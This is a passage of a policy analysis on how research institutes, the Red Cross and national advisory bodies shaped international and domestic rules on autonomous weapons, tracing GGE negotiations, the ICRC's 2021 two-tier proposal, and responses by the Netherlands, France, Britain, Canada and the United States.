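The GGE failed to agree on a report that year, but this is weak evidence against the exercises because the group decides by consensus. Persi Paoli and colleagues claimed only that lawyers, engineers and officers had learned from one another, and that this would help governments take an informed part in the talks.

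### Making a future weapon something governments can discuss

*Governing Through Anticipatory Norms* (Prem, 2022) uses UNIDIR as its main case to explain how people build rules against a harm that has barely begun. Since there were no victims to point to, someone first had to produce knowledge about what autonomous weapons would be and why governments should act early. The study uses practice theory, which examines what people in an organisation routinely do, whereas other approaches might start from governments' interests or the text of a treaty. It treats UNIDIR's research as a set of practices that turn an uncertain technology into something governments can make rules about.

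Prem's main finding is that UNIDIR may have contributed most by making the subject seem less like science fiction. A norm may depend more on making the weapons seem ordinary and already in development than on frightening pictures of the future, though such pictures attract attention.

In a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Prem separated two kinds of uncertainty. The first is whether the weapons exist and what they will do to warfare. The second is how anyone can know about a weapon that is not yet in wide use. Analogies help with the second, because air defence systems already show what can go wrong between people and automated machines. Simulations help too, and Prem cites UNIDIR's exercises, which gave officials concrete cases to judge instead of an abstract future.

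The contrast with the film *Slaughterbots* supports Prem's argument. Russia's ambassador dismissed the film as science fiction, but an expert from Russia took part in an exercise about the same kind of technology. Taking part did not commit Russia to anything, and Russia continued to oppose new legal obligations. The exercises could therefore have made the subject easier to discuss without making Russia any more willing to accept a treaty.

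Prem also describes how governments use uncertainty to delay. Some insist on a definition before they will negotiate, or define autonomy so strictly that no weapon qualifies. Others say they need more research. This creates a problem for a research institute, because governments can use an honest account of what is still unknown as an argument for waiting. The summary of the exercises ended with a dozen open questions, including whether armies should test weapons on synthetic data, which is artificial data made to resemble real data. A later list of publications from UNIDIR (2023) includes a primer on synthetic data. The primer is useful, but a delegation that wants to delay can still cite other open questions.

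### What counts as use

Institutes can easily count their readers and event participants, but these counts measure attention, which is the easiest kind of influence to achieve. UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) records downloads in 193 countries and more than 20,000 participants in UNIDIR events during 2025. The institute's first conference on AI, security and ethics brought over 500 people to Geneva.

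The same report contains two stronger claims, neither about autonomous weapons. UNIDIR built a data dashboard on flows of small arms, and the Secretary-General acknowledged its value for early warning in a report to the Security Council. UNIDIR also says that a conference on explosive weapons in towns "echoed" its recommendations. The first claim is better evidence because the Secretary-General, as a user of the research, named its source.

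One of the more specific pieces of testimony on autonomous weapons comes from a former deputy head of arms control at the German foreign office, who credits the law professor Robin Geiß with helping to inform the German position. The testimony appears in a case study that a British university submitted to the REF, the national assessment of university research. The university had an interest in presenting its work as influential, but it named the official's post and the government document that the research had informed. Attendance lists and download counts do not link SIPRI's or UNIDIR's research to a government document in this way.

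### Who pays, and what the institutes leave unsaid

| Institute or project | Funders |
|---|---|
| UNIDIR as a whole, 2025 | 44 donors, who gave $12 million, and a modest sum from the UN's regular budget |
| UNIDIR's security and technology programme, 2021 | Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Microsoft |
| SIPRI's survey, 2017 | The foreign ministries of Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland |
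| SIPRI's interviews with officials, 2025 | The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland |
| iPRAW | The German foreign office |

UNIDIR's *Funding and support* lists all five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) among UNIDIR's donors. Because UNIDIR accepts money from all five, none of them can easily dismiss it as a rival's mouthpiece. But the table shows that only a few European governments and one technology company paid for the work on autonomous weapons.

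This money arguably affects the research. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland have mainly treated human control as a way to ensure that attacks are lawful. UNIDIR's exercises took much the same approach, asking what was feasible, useful and lawful. An expert who believed that machines should never decide to kill, however accurate they became, had no obvious place to say so. Donors can also steer an institute by paying only for particular projects. In an annual report to the General Assembly, UNIDIR described the decline in funding not tied to specific projects as a risk to its autonomy.

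The design of the exercises matches the funders' views, but this does not prove bias. UNIDIR said it chose the design to get away from abstract discussion. Its 2021 summary for the GGE had a section on ethics, and the German-funded panel included ethicists. Governments may also fund researchers who already agree with them, in which case the money affects which research gets done but not what the researchers conclude.

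The German case shows that researchers can take a ministry's money and still tell it what it has failed to do. Germany paid for expert advice to the GGE but did not settle its own policy to the researchers' satisfaction. In *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper from the institute that hosted the panel, Dahlmann and Dickow told the German government to define "human control" before promoting it abroad. Five years after the panel began, SWP (2022) was still suggesting that the defence and foreign ministries prepare a national position.

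The argument for government funding is that a ministry that has paid for a study usually has an official responsible for it, who will probably read it. Governments are also more willing to nominate experts for an exercise when the organiser has not decided the conclusions in advance. UNIDIR is still asked to convene meetings, and ran five regional consultations before the February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain.

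The clearest drawback of this approach is that the institutes did not recommend which rules governments should adopt. SIPRI's survey ended with eight recommendations to the GGE but took no position on whether governments should ban autonomous weapons, regulate them or leave the law as it was. Persi Paoli and colleagues wrote that their exercises were not meant to produce a list of permissible and impermissible uses, although a treaty would need roughly such a list. Leaving out these conclusions does less harm when others are free to draw them, as campaigners did from SIPRI's survey and SIPRI itself began to do in a later report with the Red Cross. The harm is greater when the omitted question is the one that divides governments. In 2021, for example, the exercises left open whether people must always make the judgements that humanitarian law requires. Five years later, in the last session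 of the GGE's mandate, delegations were still divided over whether control had to be human.

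## Turning technical findings into legal proposals: the Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), like the research institutes, gathered experts and published what they said. It then recommended which weapons governments should prohibit. The work took seven years, from an expert meeting in March 2014 to proposed rules in May 2021, and for most of that time the ICRC left open whether the rules should be binding.

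### Why governments treat its papers differently

Governments have given the ICRC many of its tasks, whereas campaign groups choose their own causes. The Geneva Conventions allow ICRC staff to visit prisoners of war and offer help to both sides. The statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, which the parties to the Geneva Conventions helped to adopt, also make the ICRC responsible for preparing new developments in humanitarian law. A delegation can therefore reject a treaty the ICRC proposes, but it cannot easily dispute the ICRC's right to propose one.

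The ICRC has also influenced how others interpret existing law. In 2005 it published a study of customary humanitarian law, the rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. Lawyers now cite the study by rule number. The ICRC's interpretation is not final, however, and the United States disputed the study's methods.

When the ICRC announced its position on autonomous weapons in May 2021, Paul Scharre, co-author of the 2015 paper on meaningful human control, told Defense One (2021) that many states were likely to take their cues from it. His prediction has held for vocabulary, since some governments used the ICRC's working definition in their 2024 replies to the UN, but the evidence on policy is more mixed.

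### From unpredictable robots to a legal test

Representatives of 21 states and 13 independent experts attended the first expert meeting, in Geneva on 26–28 March 2014. The United States, Russia, China and Israel all took part. A roboticist told the meeting that robots become less predictable as they make more decisions for themselves, and that they adapt badly to unexpected changes in their surroundings. Another speaker said that someone could already build a weapon that selected and attacked targets by itself, if the user accepted a high rate of failures and accidents. The ICRC (2014) published its summary on 9 May, four days before governments opened their first CCW meeting on the subject, where it presented the highlights.

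A second meeting followed near Geneva on 15–16 March 2016, with 20 states and 14 experts. The ICRC's working definition did not distinguish between automated and autonomous weapons, and some participants objected that it included weapons that states already considered lawful. The ICRC replied that it was not defining what to prohibit, and that existing weapons could show where the limits should lie.

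One speaker then proposed a test under which a weapon might be "unlawfully autonomous" if nobody could reasonably predict that it would comply with the law. Existing weapons stayed predictable because armed forces restricted what they did and where. The ICRC's report on the 2016 meeting does not name the speaker, but it shows that the link between predictability and legality was under discussion five years before the ICRC proposed a ban. Participants also saw that the test would be hard to apply. A ground robot with strict limits on its target but a free choice of route might still harm civilians by driving through a village.

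The ICRC next consulted robotics and AI specialists who had no particular connection with weapons, including one from DeepMind. It held a round table with them in June 2018 to learn how civilian industries control autonomous machines. The ICRC's resulting paper, *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), distinguished three properties that diplomats often confused, using two existing weapons as examples.

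| Property | Anti-personnel landmine | Loitering weapon that attacks radars |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: does it work as designed? | It explodes whenever enough weight presses on it | It always detects the signal and dives at the source |
| Narrow predictability: does the user know how it works? | Yes, any weight above a set level triggers it | Yes, a particular type of radar signal triggers it |
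| Broad predictability: does the user know what will result? | No, the victim could be a soldier or a child | No, the user does not know which radar it will hit, when, or who will be nearby |

Better engineering can make a weapon more reliable, but the user may still not know whom it will hit. According to the paper, limits on the task, the surroundings, the area and the time make the result more predictable. Machine learning can make even the weapon's internal process unpredictable. Human supervision is not a complete solution either, according to the paper, because operators trust machines too much or lose track of what the machines are doing. Air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before anyone could stop them. The ICRC (2019) also submitted these findings to the GGE as a working paper.

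The last preparatory step was a joint project with SIPRI, which the Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries funded. At a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, participants considered fictional weapons on land, at sea and in the air. They included Richard Moyes of Article 36 and Ljupco Gjorgjinski, a North Macedonian diplomat who chaired the GGE's session in September 2020. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, then set out three kinds of control:

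- limits on the weapon, such as its targets, area and operating time
- control of the surroundings, for instance by keeping civilians out
- supervision by a person who can intervene

Most situations would need all three types of measure, and a weakness in one would require more of the others. If an enemy can jam the radio link, for example, the operator cannot count on being able to intervene, so the weapon needs a narrower range of targets and a fail-safe. For weapons used against people, Boulanin and colleagues thought close human involvement was likely to be necessary in all circumstances. But they did not recommend a ban, and they said governments could adopt the measures as rules, standards or best practices, so a government that opposed a treaty could still use the whole report.

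### What the ICRC proposed in 2021

On 12 May 2021 the ICRC (2021) gave up this neutrality about the form of the limits and called for new legally binding rules. It made three recommendations:

1. Prohibit autonomous weapons whose design or manner of use means that their "effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".
2. Prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons".
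3. Regulate all others through a combination of limits on targets (for example, only objects that are military by nature), on duration, area and scale, and on situations of use (for example, only where no civilians or civilian objects are present), together with requirements for effective human supervision and timely intervention and deactivation.

The first recommendation was that a treaty expressly prohibit weapons so unpredictable that commanders cannot reasonably anticipate what will trigger a strike. The ICRC argued that these weapons were already unlawful. Customary law forbids weapons that their users cannot aim at a particular military target, or whose effects they cannot keep within legal limits, and commanders can do neither if they cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike. The ICRC also argued that lawyers reviewing such a weapon before it enters service cannot judge whether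 it is lawful, and that it is harder to hold anyone responsible for a wrongful strike when nobody can explain why the weapon hit that target.

The scope of the ban depends on the word "sufficiently". Every autonomous weapon is unpredictable in the broad sense, so a ban with no threshold would cover the Phalanx. The ICRC has never given a figure for this threshold, and its 2019 paper helps to explain why. If software is 94% confident that an object is a pedestrian, engineers cannot say whether that is good enough, or whether 99.9% would be. Testing can also only estimate such figures.

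The ICRC later made the test stricter in one respect. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), it asks that users be able to understand, predict and explain how a weapon functions as well as its effects, and gives machine learning as an example of what is likely to make effects unpredictable. Suppose a weapon with a neural network struck only warships in years of trials on the open sea. Its user could predict the effects fairly well but might be unable to explain how the network recognised a ship.

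The ICRC gave different reasons for the ban on targeting people. A soldier may surrender or be wounded between the weapon's launch and its strike, and a civilian who has been fighting may stop. Sensors cannot reliably detect such changes. The ICRC also objected on ethical grounds to letting a machine process decide who dies. In 2018 it had written that ethical concerns might "perhaps" rule out such weapons. Article 36 published a paper on targeting people in November 2019, which the ICRC cited in 2021. Campaigners may therefore have encouraged the ICRC to go further, though they did not give it the idea.

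### Where the two-tier approach came from

Diplomats call this combination of prohibitions and regulations the two-tier approach. The ICRC gave it a clear and influential form but did not invent it. A 1907 treaty banned drifting sea mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control, and set conditions for other mines. Several proposals on autonomous weapons made before May 2021 also had this structure.

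| Date | Proposal |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | Stop Killer Robots combines prohibitions with positive duties in its treaty elements |
| September 2020 | Supporters of a treaty call for both prohibitions and regulations in the GGE |
| 29 April 2021 | The French defence ministry's ethics committee advises renouncing fully autonomous lethal weapons and allowing partly autonomous ones under conditions |
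| 12 May 2021 | The ICRC publishes its position |
| June 2021 | Brazil, Chile and Mexico submit a joint paper on elements of a framework, and six other states submit another |
| 2021 | France and Germany propose outlawing fully autonomous weapons outside human control and regulating others |
| July 2022 | France and Germany repeat the approach with five other European governments |
| 2023 | The United States and several allies submit draft articles with prohibitions and other measures |

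In September 2020, delegations already wanted predictability and explainability, among other things, according to Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021). Human Rights Watch had helped write the campaign's treaty elements, so it had an interest in finding that governments agreed with them, but it cites their statements one by one. The ten mostly Latin American states that proposed a ban on weapons without "sufficient predictability" in 2021 could have taken the idea from the ICRC or from the 2020 debate.

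France and Germany probably reached the idea independently of the ICRC. In 2017 they had proposed only a political declaration, and their later prohibition covered weapons outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The ICRC's test concerned unpredictability, and a weapon can behave unpredictably even under a responsible commander. New Zealand's Cabinet came closer to the ICRC's position in November 2021, when it agreed to seek a ban that also depended partly on unpredictability. The timing and wording suggest that the ICRC influenced this decision, but the Cabinet minute alone does not prove it.

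The best textual evidence of the ICRC's influence concerns its third recommendation. In 2021 the ICRC asked for limits on the "duration, geographical scope and scale of use". The GGE's 2023 report advised states to limit, when necessary, the duration, geographical scope and scale of a weapon's operation. Three matching terms in the same order are stronger evidence of borrowing than a common phrase such as "human control", although the GGE may have taken them from a government's paper rather than directly from the ICRC.

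Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* praised both the two-part structure of the ICRC's position and its demand for new law. The structure spread much more easily than the demand. By 2023 even opponents of a treaty were using the structure. The American-led draft articles also listed prohibitions, but for weapons that existing law already made unlawful.

### The joint appeal and the rolling text

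In October 2023 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, jointly urged governments to negotiate a binding treaty with clear prohibitions and restrictions and to finish by 2026. They called the autonomous targeting of people "a moral line that we must not cross". Guterres had already proposed the same deadline, along with a two-tier treaty, in a policy brief that July, though Ethik und Militär's *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an essay by a treaty supporter, describes the deadline as unprecedented.

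The General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted its first resolution on the subject less than a month after the appeal. The appeal may have won the resolution some votes, but Austria and its partners had been building support since at least October 2022, when 70 states made a joint statement at the Assembly. The appeal achieved less in Geneva, where the mandate that the CCW parties agreed in November 2023 neither promised a treaty nor set a deadline for one.

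The chair's rolling text allowed for both prohibitions and regulations, but governments left out or weakened most of what the ICRC wanted in them.

| What the ICRC proposed in 2021 | What governments did with it |
|---|---|
| A ban on insufficiently predictable weapons | The rolling text at first required predictability instead. Negotiators removed this, restored it in July 2026 and reportedly removed it again in September |
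| A ban on targeting people | The 2024 and 2025 versions of the rolling text did not include it |
| Limits on targets, such as only objects military by nature | Limits on target types stayed in the December 2025 text, but the restriction to military objectives later disappeared |
| Limits on duration, area and scale | Duration and area stayed, with no maximum. The limit on the number of engagements disappeared |
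| Use only where civilians are absent | The GGE's 2023 report did not include it |
| Supervision, intervention and deactivation | The December 2025 text required a way to deactivate or disable the weapon. A requirement for human review of targets reportedly disappeared in September 2026 |

Meanwhile the ICRC became more demanding. In 2021 it had given, as an example of a possible limit, restricting targets to objects that are military by nature. By 2025 it wanted a treaty to require this. In the March 2026 edition of its legal paper, it stated that commanders must ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. This would be very hard to do for a drone that searches a wide area for hours.

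### Why blinding lasers were easier

The ICRC's best precedent is Protocol IV to the CCW, which governments adopted in October 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons. The ICRC prepared for it in much the same way, by holding expert meetings from 1989 to 1991. Governments also disagreed then about whether existing law already covered the weapon. According to Human Rights Watch (2021), they adopted a specific ban anyway because it would make the law clear.

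Medical knowledge was easier to turn into a rule than knowledge about software. Protocol IV prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, which it defines partly as vision worse than 20/200 on an eye chart using both eyes. Doctors can measure that, but engineers have no comparable test for whether a weapon is predictable enough in a place where nobody has used it before.

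Armed forces also gave up little under the laser ban. They could keep lasers that measure distances, guide bombs or disable an enemy's optical equipment, and Protocol IV does not cover blindness that results incidentally from their legitimate use. No army had yet put blinding lasers into general service. But armed forces already used some autonomous weapons when the ICRC published its position on them, and many wanted more.

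The ban on targeting people resembles Protocol IV most closely. It would not cover air defence guns or radar-hunting weapons, just as the landmine treaty did not cover anti-vehicle mines. In 2021 armies would also have given up little by accepting it, because landmines were the only autonomous weapons the ICRC knew were being used against people. But armies may see more value in a weapon that finds enemy soldiers by itself than they saw in lasers that blind them.

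### Whether existing law is enough

In 2021 most governments that expressed a view in the GGE wanted new law, but India, Russia and the United States considered existing humanitarian law sufficient. They argue that it applies to every weapon, whatever its technology. It already prohibits indiscriminate weapons and disproportionate attacks, requires precautions, and leaves states to review new weapons themselves. Russia has argued that these rules need no modernising. The United States adds that autonomy could make attacks more accurate, so a premature ban might lead to more civilian deaths.

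The ICRC's legal analysis gives some support to opponents who ask what a treaty would add. In its 2025 paper, the ICRC says that its recommendations are based on existing rules and that a rigorous weapons review should already produce many of the limits it wants. It also argues that the duty of precaution may require a commander to choose an ordinary weapon over an autonomous one if that would let a person intervene and reduce the harm to civilians.

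The ICRC replies that governments disagree about what the existing rules require, so one may in good faith build a weapon that another considers unlawful. SIPRI (2021) also found that states and experts disputed how far the law limits these weapons. The ICRC fears that, without clear rules, armed forces will gradually adopt practices that weaken the protection the law now gives. It adds that states have often banned weapons that the general rules did not prohibit outright. In a statement to the GGE, the ICRC pointed out that the CCW itself affirms the need to keep developing the law.

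The ICRC rejects comparing the accuracy of people with that of machines. It argues that people use both autonomous and other weapons, but that with an autonomous weapon they do not choose the specific target, so they know less about what they will hit. This argument is persuasive for a drone that searches a wide area, but less so when the alternative is an unguided shell, whose crew may not know who is at the coordinates. A munition that checks for a tank before it explodes could do less harm than the shell.

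In 2021, Portugal suggested a compromise, a non-binding compendium of the existing law that applies to autonomous weapons. Several opponents of a treaty took up the idea, though Portugal did not mean it to rule a treaty out. Austria answered that academics and civil society had already done this work, and the Philippines called the proposal a "distraction". A compendium could clarify the law where governments already agree, but it could not settle disputes such as whether an operator must be able to stop a weapon after launch.

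A compendium of existing law also could not contain a general ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because no such rule exists. The ICRC says only that these weapons would pose a significant risk of violations in any realistic combat situation, and it relies on ethics for the rest of its case. This ban would add more to existing law than any other part of a treaty, but few governments mentioned a need for it in their 2024 replies to the UN.

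## Advising ministries and parliaments at home

Governments often answer their advisers at home, whereas none had to answer the recommendations that the Red Cross addressed to all of them. The Dutch and British governments, for example, reply in writing to each recommendation of an official inquiry and say whether they accept it. Readers can then compare the reply with what the country's diplomats did next.

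### The Netherlands: from human control to a ban

In October 2015 two permanent Dutch councils, one on international affairs and one on international law, published a joint report subtitled "The Need for Meaningful Human Control". They advised against a moratorium, which they considered neither useful nor feasible, and proposed human control as the basis of Dutch policy. They defined an autonomous weapon as one that attacks targets matching preset criteria after a person has decided to deploy it, knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun. The cabinet accepted the main advice in 2016, and the Dutch delegation put the councils' definition in a working paper for the first GGE session in 2017. The definition's wording is long and distinctive, so its reuse is good evidence that the councils shaped the delegation's vocabulary.

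The Dutch government later asked for an update, partly to prepare for the CCW's review conference at the end of 2021. The councils published *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Importance of Regulation and Investment* (2021) on 3 December, the same month as the conference. The cabinet did not reply until 17 June 2022, so the advice probably came too late for the conference. Its reply, *Kabinetsreactie op het AIV/CAVV advies ‘Autonome wapensystemen’* (2022), addressed each of the ten recommendations.

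| What the councils recommended | What the cabinet answered |
|---|---|
| Seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons | Accepted in full, for example as a CCW protocol |
| Work harder for rules on partly autonomous weapons, starting from meaningful human control | Accepted, but without a fixed definition of the term |
| Urge all states to review the legality of new weapons, and to publish the results | Accepted in part, because compulsory publication could expose security or commercial secrets |
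| Let the Dutch weapons review committee also coordinate talks with companies and research institutes | Rejected, because this would blur the committee's legal task |

In the same letter the Dutch government sorted countries into four groups and admitted that the Netherlands had "long" belonged to the one that wanted to clarify existing law but was not ready to support a ban. The next month it joined France, Germany and four other European governments in a working paper that took the two-tier approach. The government had therefore changed both its stated position and its conduct in the negotiations.

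It is harder to say how much of this the councils caused. The Dutch parliament had called for binding rules in 2019, and France and Germany had already proposed the same two-part structure in 2021. The cabinet's letter also cites the Red Cross's 2021 position and its joint report with SIPRI, though only to support the point that the degree of control needed depends on the situation. A government that asks for a second opinion on its policy may also already be thinking of changing it. Still, the cabinet wrote that the advice and its own reply would be the starting point for further policy, which is stronger evidence of influence than similar wording. The councils probably influenced the new position, but they may have hastened a change that was coming anyway.

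The cabinet also made sure that the change would restrict the armed forces little. It warned against a definition broad enough to include the Goalkeeper, a ship's gun similar to the Phalanx, or the Patriot air defence system. It also wanted the defence ministry to stay free to study fully autonomous weapons that an enemy might use. The councils had not asked for more than this. Their paper had the word "investment" in its title, and they wanted the Netherlands to have partly autonomous weapons of its own.

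### France: a distinction that protects most weapons

The French defence ministry's ethics committee, the Comité d'éthique de la défense, distinguished two kinds of lethal weapon in its opinion of 29 April 2021, *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux*. It called them SALA and SALIA, after their French initials. A SALA is fully autonomous and can change its own operating rules beyond the limits first set for it and decide to act without a commander's assessment of the situation. A SALIA has some autonomy, and its commander can let it identify and attack targets only for a limited time, in a limited area and under set conditions.

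The committee advised France never to use, build or export a SALA, because such a weapon would break the chain of command, violate military ethics and give no assurance that it would comply with the law. It accepted SALIA with safeguards. For instance, only the chain of command could change a mission's objectives, and one machine could not give another a task beyond its original limits. A drone that spends six hours searching a large area for armoured vehicles would count as a SALIA if a commander had set the area, the time and the targets. The French ban would therefore not cover many of the weapons that worry campaigners.

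The committee noted that the French government had already renounced fully autonomous weapons, so the committee did not persuade it to do so. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 72* (2020) quotes the armed forces minister as saying in April 2019 that the Terminator would not parade down the Champs-Élysées on Bastille Day. A July 2020 parliamentary report found that the forces saw no operational use for a fully autonomous lethal weapon, according to the Assemblée nationale.

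The committee may have influenced how the ministry described what it had given up. ActuIA reported that the ministry said it would study the opinion, and in the same statement condemned weapons that could change their rules for using lethal force "beyond the framework of use initially set". This is almost the committee's definition of a SALA. But the committee belongs to the ministry, so either could have taken the wording from the other.

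The same difficulty arises in Geneva. The chain of command was central both to the opinion of the Comité d'éthique de la défense and to the ban that France and Germany proposed in 2021. But it had also been central to the 2020 parliamentary report, and any French officer would defend it without advice. The committee's clearest contribution was its 25 recommendations on how to design and use the weapons France would keep. The ministry evidently found the committee useful, since a later minister, Sébastien Lecornu, asked it for another opinion, on AI and defence in general.

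### Britain: why the government would not define the weapons

The House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British parliament, set up a committee on AI in weapons in January 2023. The committee took evidence from experts and reported on 1 December. One of its main recommendations was that the government adopt working definitions of fully and partly autonomous weapons. The committee thought Britain could not make good policy or take a full part in international talks without them.

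In February 2024, the UK government refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), it said that other participants in the debate tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems. It called this a threat to British defence interests, particularly given Russia's war in Ukraine. It also objected that a definition based on what a weapon could do might cover systems that their users had prevented from acting autonomously.

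Britain was unusually frank in explaining that it declined to adopt a definition partly because doing so might lead to a negotiation. Some governments say they cannot negotiate until everyone agrees on a definition. The committee's experts could not have changed Britain's answer by offering a better definition, because a clearer one would have been even more useful to supporters of a treaty.

The UK Government accepted the advice that would not restrict what it could buy. It agreed that people must remain accountable and that operators need proper training, though not as much technical knowledge as a software engineer. It promised "meaningful human control", the campaigners' phrase, "through context-appropriate human involvement", the defence ministry's own. In Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*, critics said the response merely confirmed a course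 the government had already chosen.

Britain's conduct in the GGE supports the critics. In 2023, while the inquiry was under way, Britain co-sponsored the American-led draft articles, which would have added no new prohibitions. In September 2026 its delegation was still arguing that human mechanisms were only one kind of control that might be necessary. The inquiry got the government to explain its position in public, which made that position easier to criticise but did not change it.

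### Canada: an instruction and what followed

In November 2017, just before the GGE first met, more than 200 Canadian AI researchers wrote to Prime Minister Justin Trudeau. They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning. They asked Canada to support a ban at the meeting and to work with other states towards a treaty. More than 100 Australian researchers sent a similar letter to their prime minister that month.

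Canada did not announce support for a ban at the meeting. But in December 2019 Trudeau instructed the new foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, to "advance international efforts to ban the development and use of fully autonomous weapons systems". Heads of government rarely adopt a demand of scientists and campaigners so explicitly. It is hard to credit the letter alone, because the instruction came two years after it and Canadian campaigners had also been lobbying for a ban.

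The instruction had little visible effect in Geneva. Canada was not on campaigners' 2020 list of 30 states that supported a ban. In March 2022 it joined the United States, Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea in proposing non-binding principles and good practices. A year later it co-sponsored the American-led draft articles. In September 2026 it still resisted treating the measures for human control as obligations.

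Canadian officials could reply that the draft articles did contain prohibitions, and that Trudeau had mentioned only "fully autonomous" weapons. If that term means weapons for which no human commander is responsible, Canada could say it had kept the promise. But the researchers wanted new restrictions, not a restatement of existing law.

The instruction seems to have achieved little. Australia's government never gave one, yet by 2022 Australia and Canada were co-sponsoring the same papers. Both are close military allies of the United States, and Canada's defence department had supported work to reconcile the American and the campaigners' terms for human control before the researchers wrote their letter. So an expert who obtains a promise from a prime minister still needs to find out who will write the delegation's next working paper.

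### The experts who wrote American policy

In the United States, some experts wrote the policy themselves. Paul Scharre, then a Pentagon official, led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. The department issued it on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, the campaign's first report. The directive had been in preparation for much longer, so the report almost certainly did not influence it.

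The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does, and requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. Human-supervised weapons that defend a ship or base against sudden attack are exempt from this review. The directive sets a procedure for developers to follow and does not ban any category of weapon.

The department revised the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who had written the 2015 paper on meaningful human control with Scharre, then led the office responsible. The revision kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior review, created a working group to help with reviews, and added a set of ethical principles for AI. Horowitz and Scharre, who had both moved between research and government, had more direct influence on American policy than any outside group could show,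 partly because they worked within limits the department could accept. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

The US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers whose first chair was Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company. *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) reports that experts from OpenAI, Microsoft, Facebook and Google, among others, helped draft them. The board recommended in October 2019 that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department adopted all five in February 2020.

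The department also edited the board's principles. For the principle "governable", the board had wanted people or an automatic mechanism to be able to shut down a system that showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The department kept the ability to shut systems down but removed the reference to escalation. Because the five headings are identical and the text beneath them is nearly identical, this is one of the clearest cases of outside advice entering a defence policy, although the board asked for very little that the department did not already want.

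### The case that autonomy can spare civilians

Experts in defence ministries do more than look for ways to limit autonomy. Many of them believe that it could make war less deadly for civilians. The United States set out the technical argument in a working paper for the GGE in 2018. It said that software could:

- disarm a munition that misses its target or stays unexploded
- show commanders where civilians are, and estimate the harm an attack would do
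- guide a weapon to the intended target more accurately than a person could
- reduce the need to fire back at once, because a machine can take a risk that a soldier cannot

The French committee listed greater precision and fewer errors among the benefits of partly autonomous weapons, and the Dutch councils considered such weapons generally more precise. Witnesses told the House of Lords inquiry that autonomous weapons with appropriate controls could reduce civilian casualties, according to Naval Technology.

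An imaginary example shows how the argument works. An army needs 30 unguided shells to destroy a vehicle, and each shell has a 0.5% chance of harming a civilian. If the risks are independent, the chance that the attack harms at least one civilian is 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14%. With munitions that recognise vehicles, the army needs only two shots. Even if each has a 2% chance of harming a civilian, the chance for the whole attack is only about 4%.

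The result depends on what the autonomous weapon replaces. It might do worse than a guided missile whose operator watches the target until impact. The result also depends on how often the army attacks. With shells, 100 attacks would harm civilians about 14 times. If the new munition is so cheap and safe for its users that the army makes 400 attacks instead, about 16 of them would harm civilians, even though each attack is much less likely to do so.

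Lord Lisvane, a member of the committee, suggested that an attack by an autonomous weapon might be "pressed home with more fervour" than one by pilots afraid of being shot down. The Dutch councils likewise expected these weapons to lower the threshold for using force. The technical argument is still a good reason not to ban every use of autonomy, but it does not show that total harm would fall. It also rests mostly on how weapons could be designed. Data on civilian harm in comparable attacks would be stronger evidence, but armed forces rarely publish them.

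### When the experts work for companies

The people who know most about military AI increasingly work for the companies that make it. Bode and Huelss (2023) found in *Constructing Expertise* that these companies influence European Union policy in two ways. The EU invites them to advise it (the "front door"), as it did when it set up the Global Tech Panel, whose members included Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and DeepMind's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Companies also make design choices that determine what the technology can do and how people use it, and the EU's rules then have to fit the products (the "back door").

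Formal advisory bodies at least have a list of members, but experts who shape policy through design choices leave hardly any record of it. An engineer who decides how much information an operator sees may never think of it as a policy decision. Bode and Huelss call the resulting authority "liquid" because it mixes formal political power with informal expertise.

The effect on governments' positions in Geneva is uncertain. The EU's AI Act does not apply to military uses, and *The European Union's missing voice* (Javadi, Onderco and Vanhoonacker, 2025) found that Austria, France, Germany and the Netherlands preferred to shape the rules in forums outside the EU. A company that persuaded the EU's foreign policy officials might therefore gain little influence over these four governments. But their armed forces buy from the same industry, so companies would still have an indirect way to influence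 them, whichever forum they chose.

Johansen and Kruck offer a theory of how states respond to this dependence. A state wants competent companies, which requires giving them freedom, but it also wants to control what they do with a dangerous technology, and it cannot maximise both. The priority it favours depends on how fast the technology is changing and how intensely the state competes with rival powers. The theory predicts four approaches, and Johansen and Kruck matched each to a period of American policy.

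| | Moderate competition between powers | Strong competition between powers |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate technological change** | The state and companies build capacity together (1990s) | The state builds its own capacity (mid to late 2010s) |
| **Strong technological change** | Companies largely regulate themselves (2000s to mid-2010s) | The state imposes strict rules and penalties on companies (early 2020s) |

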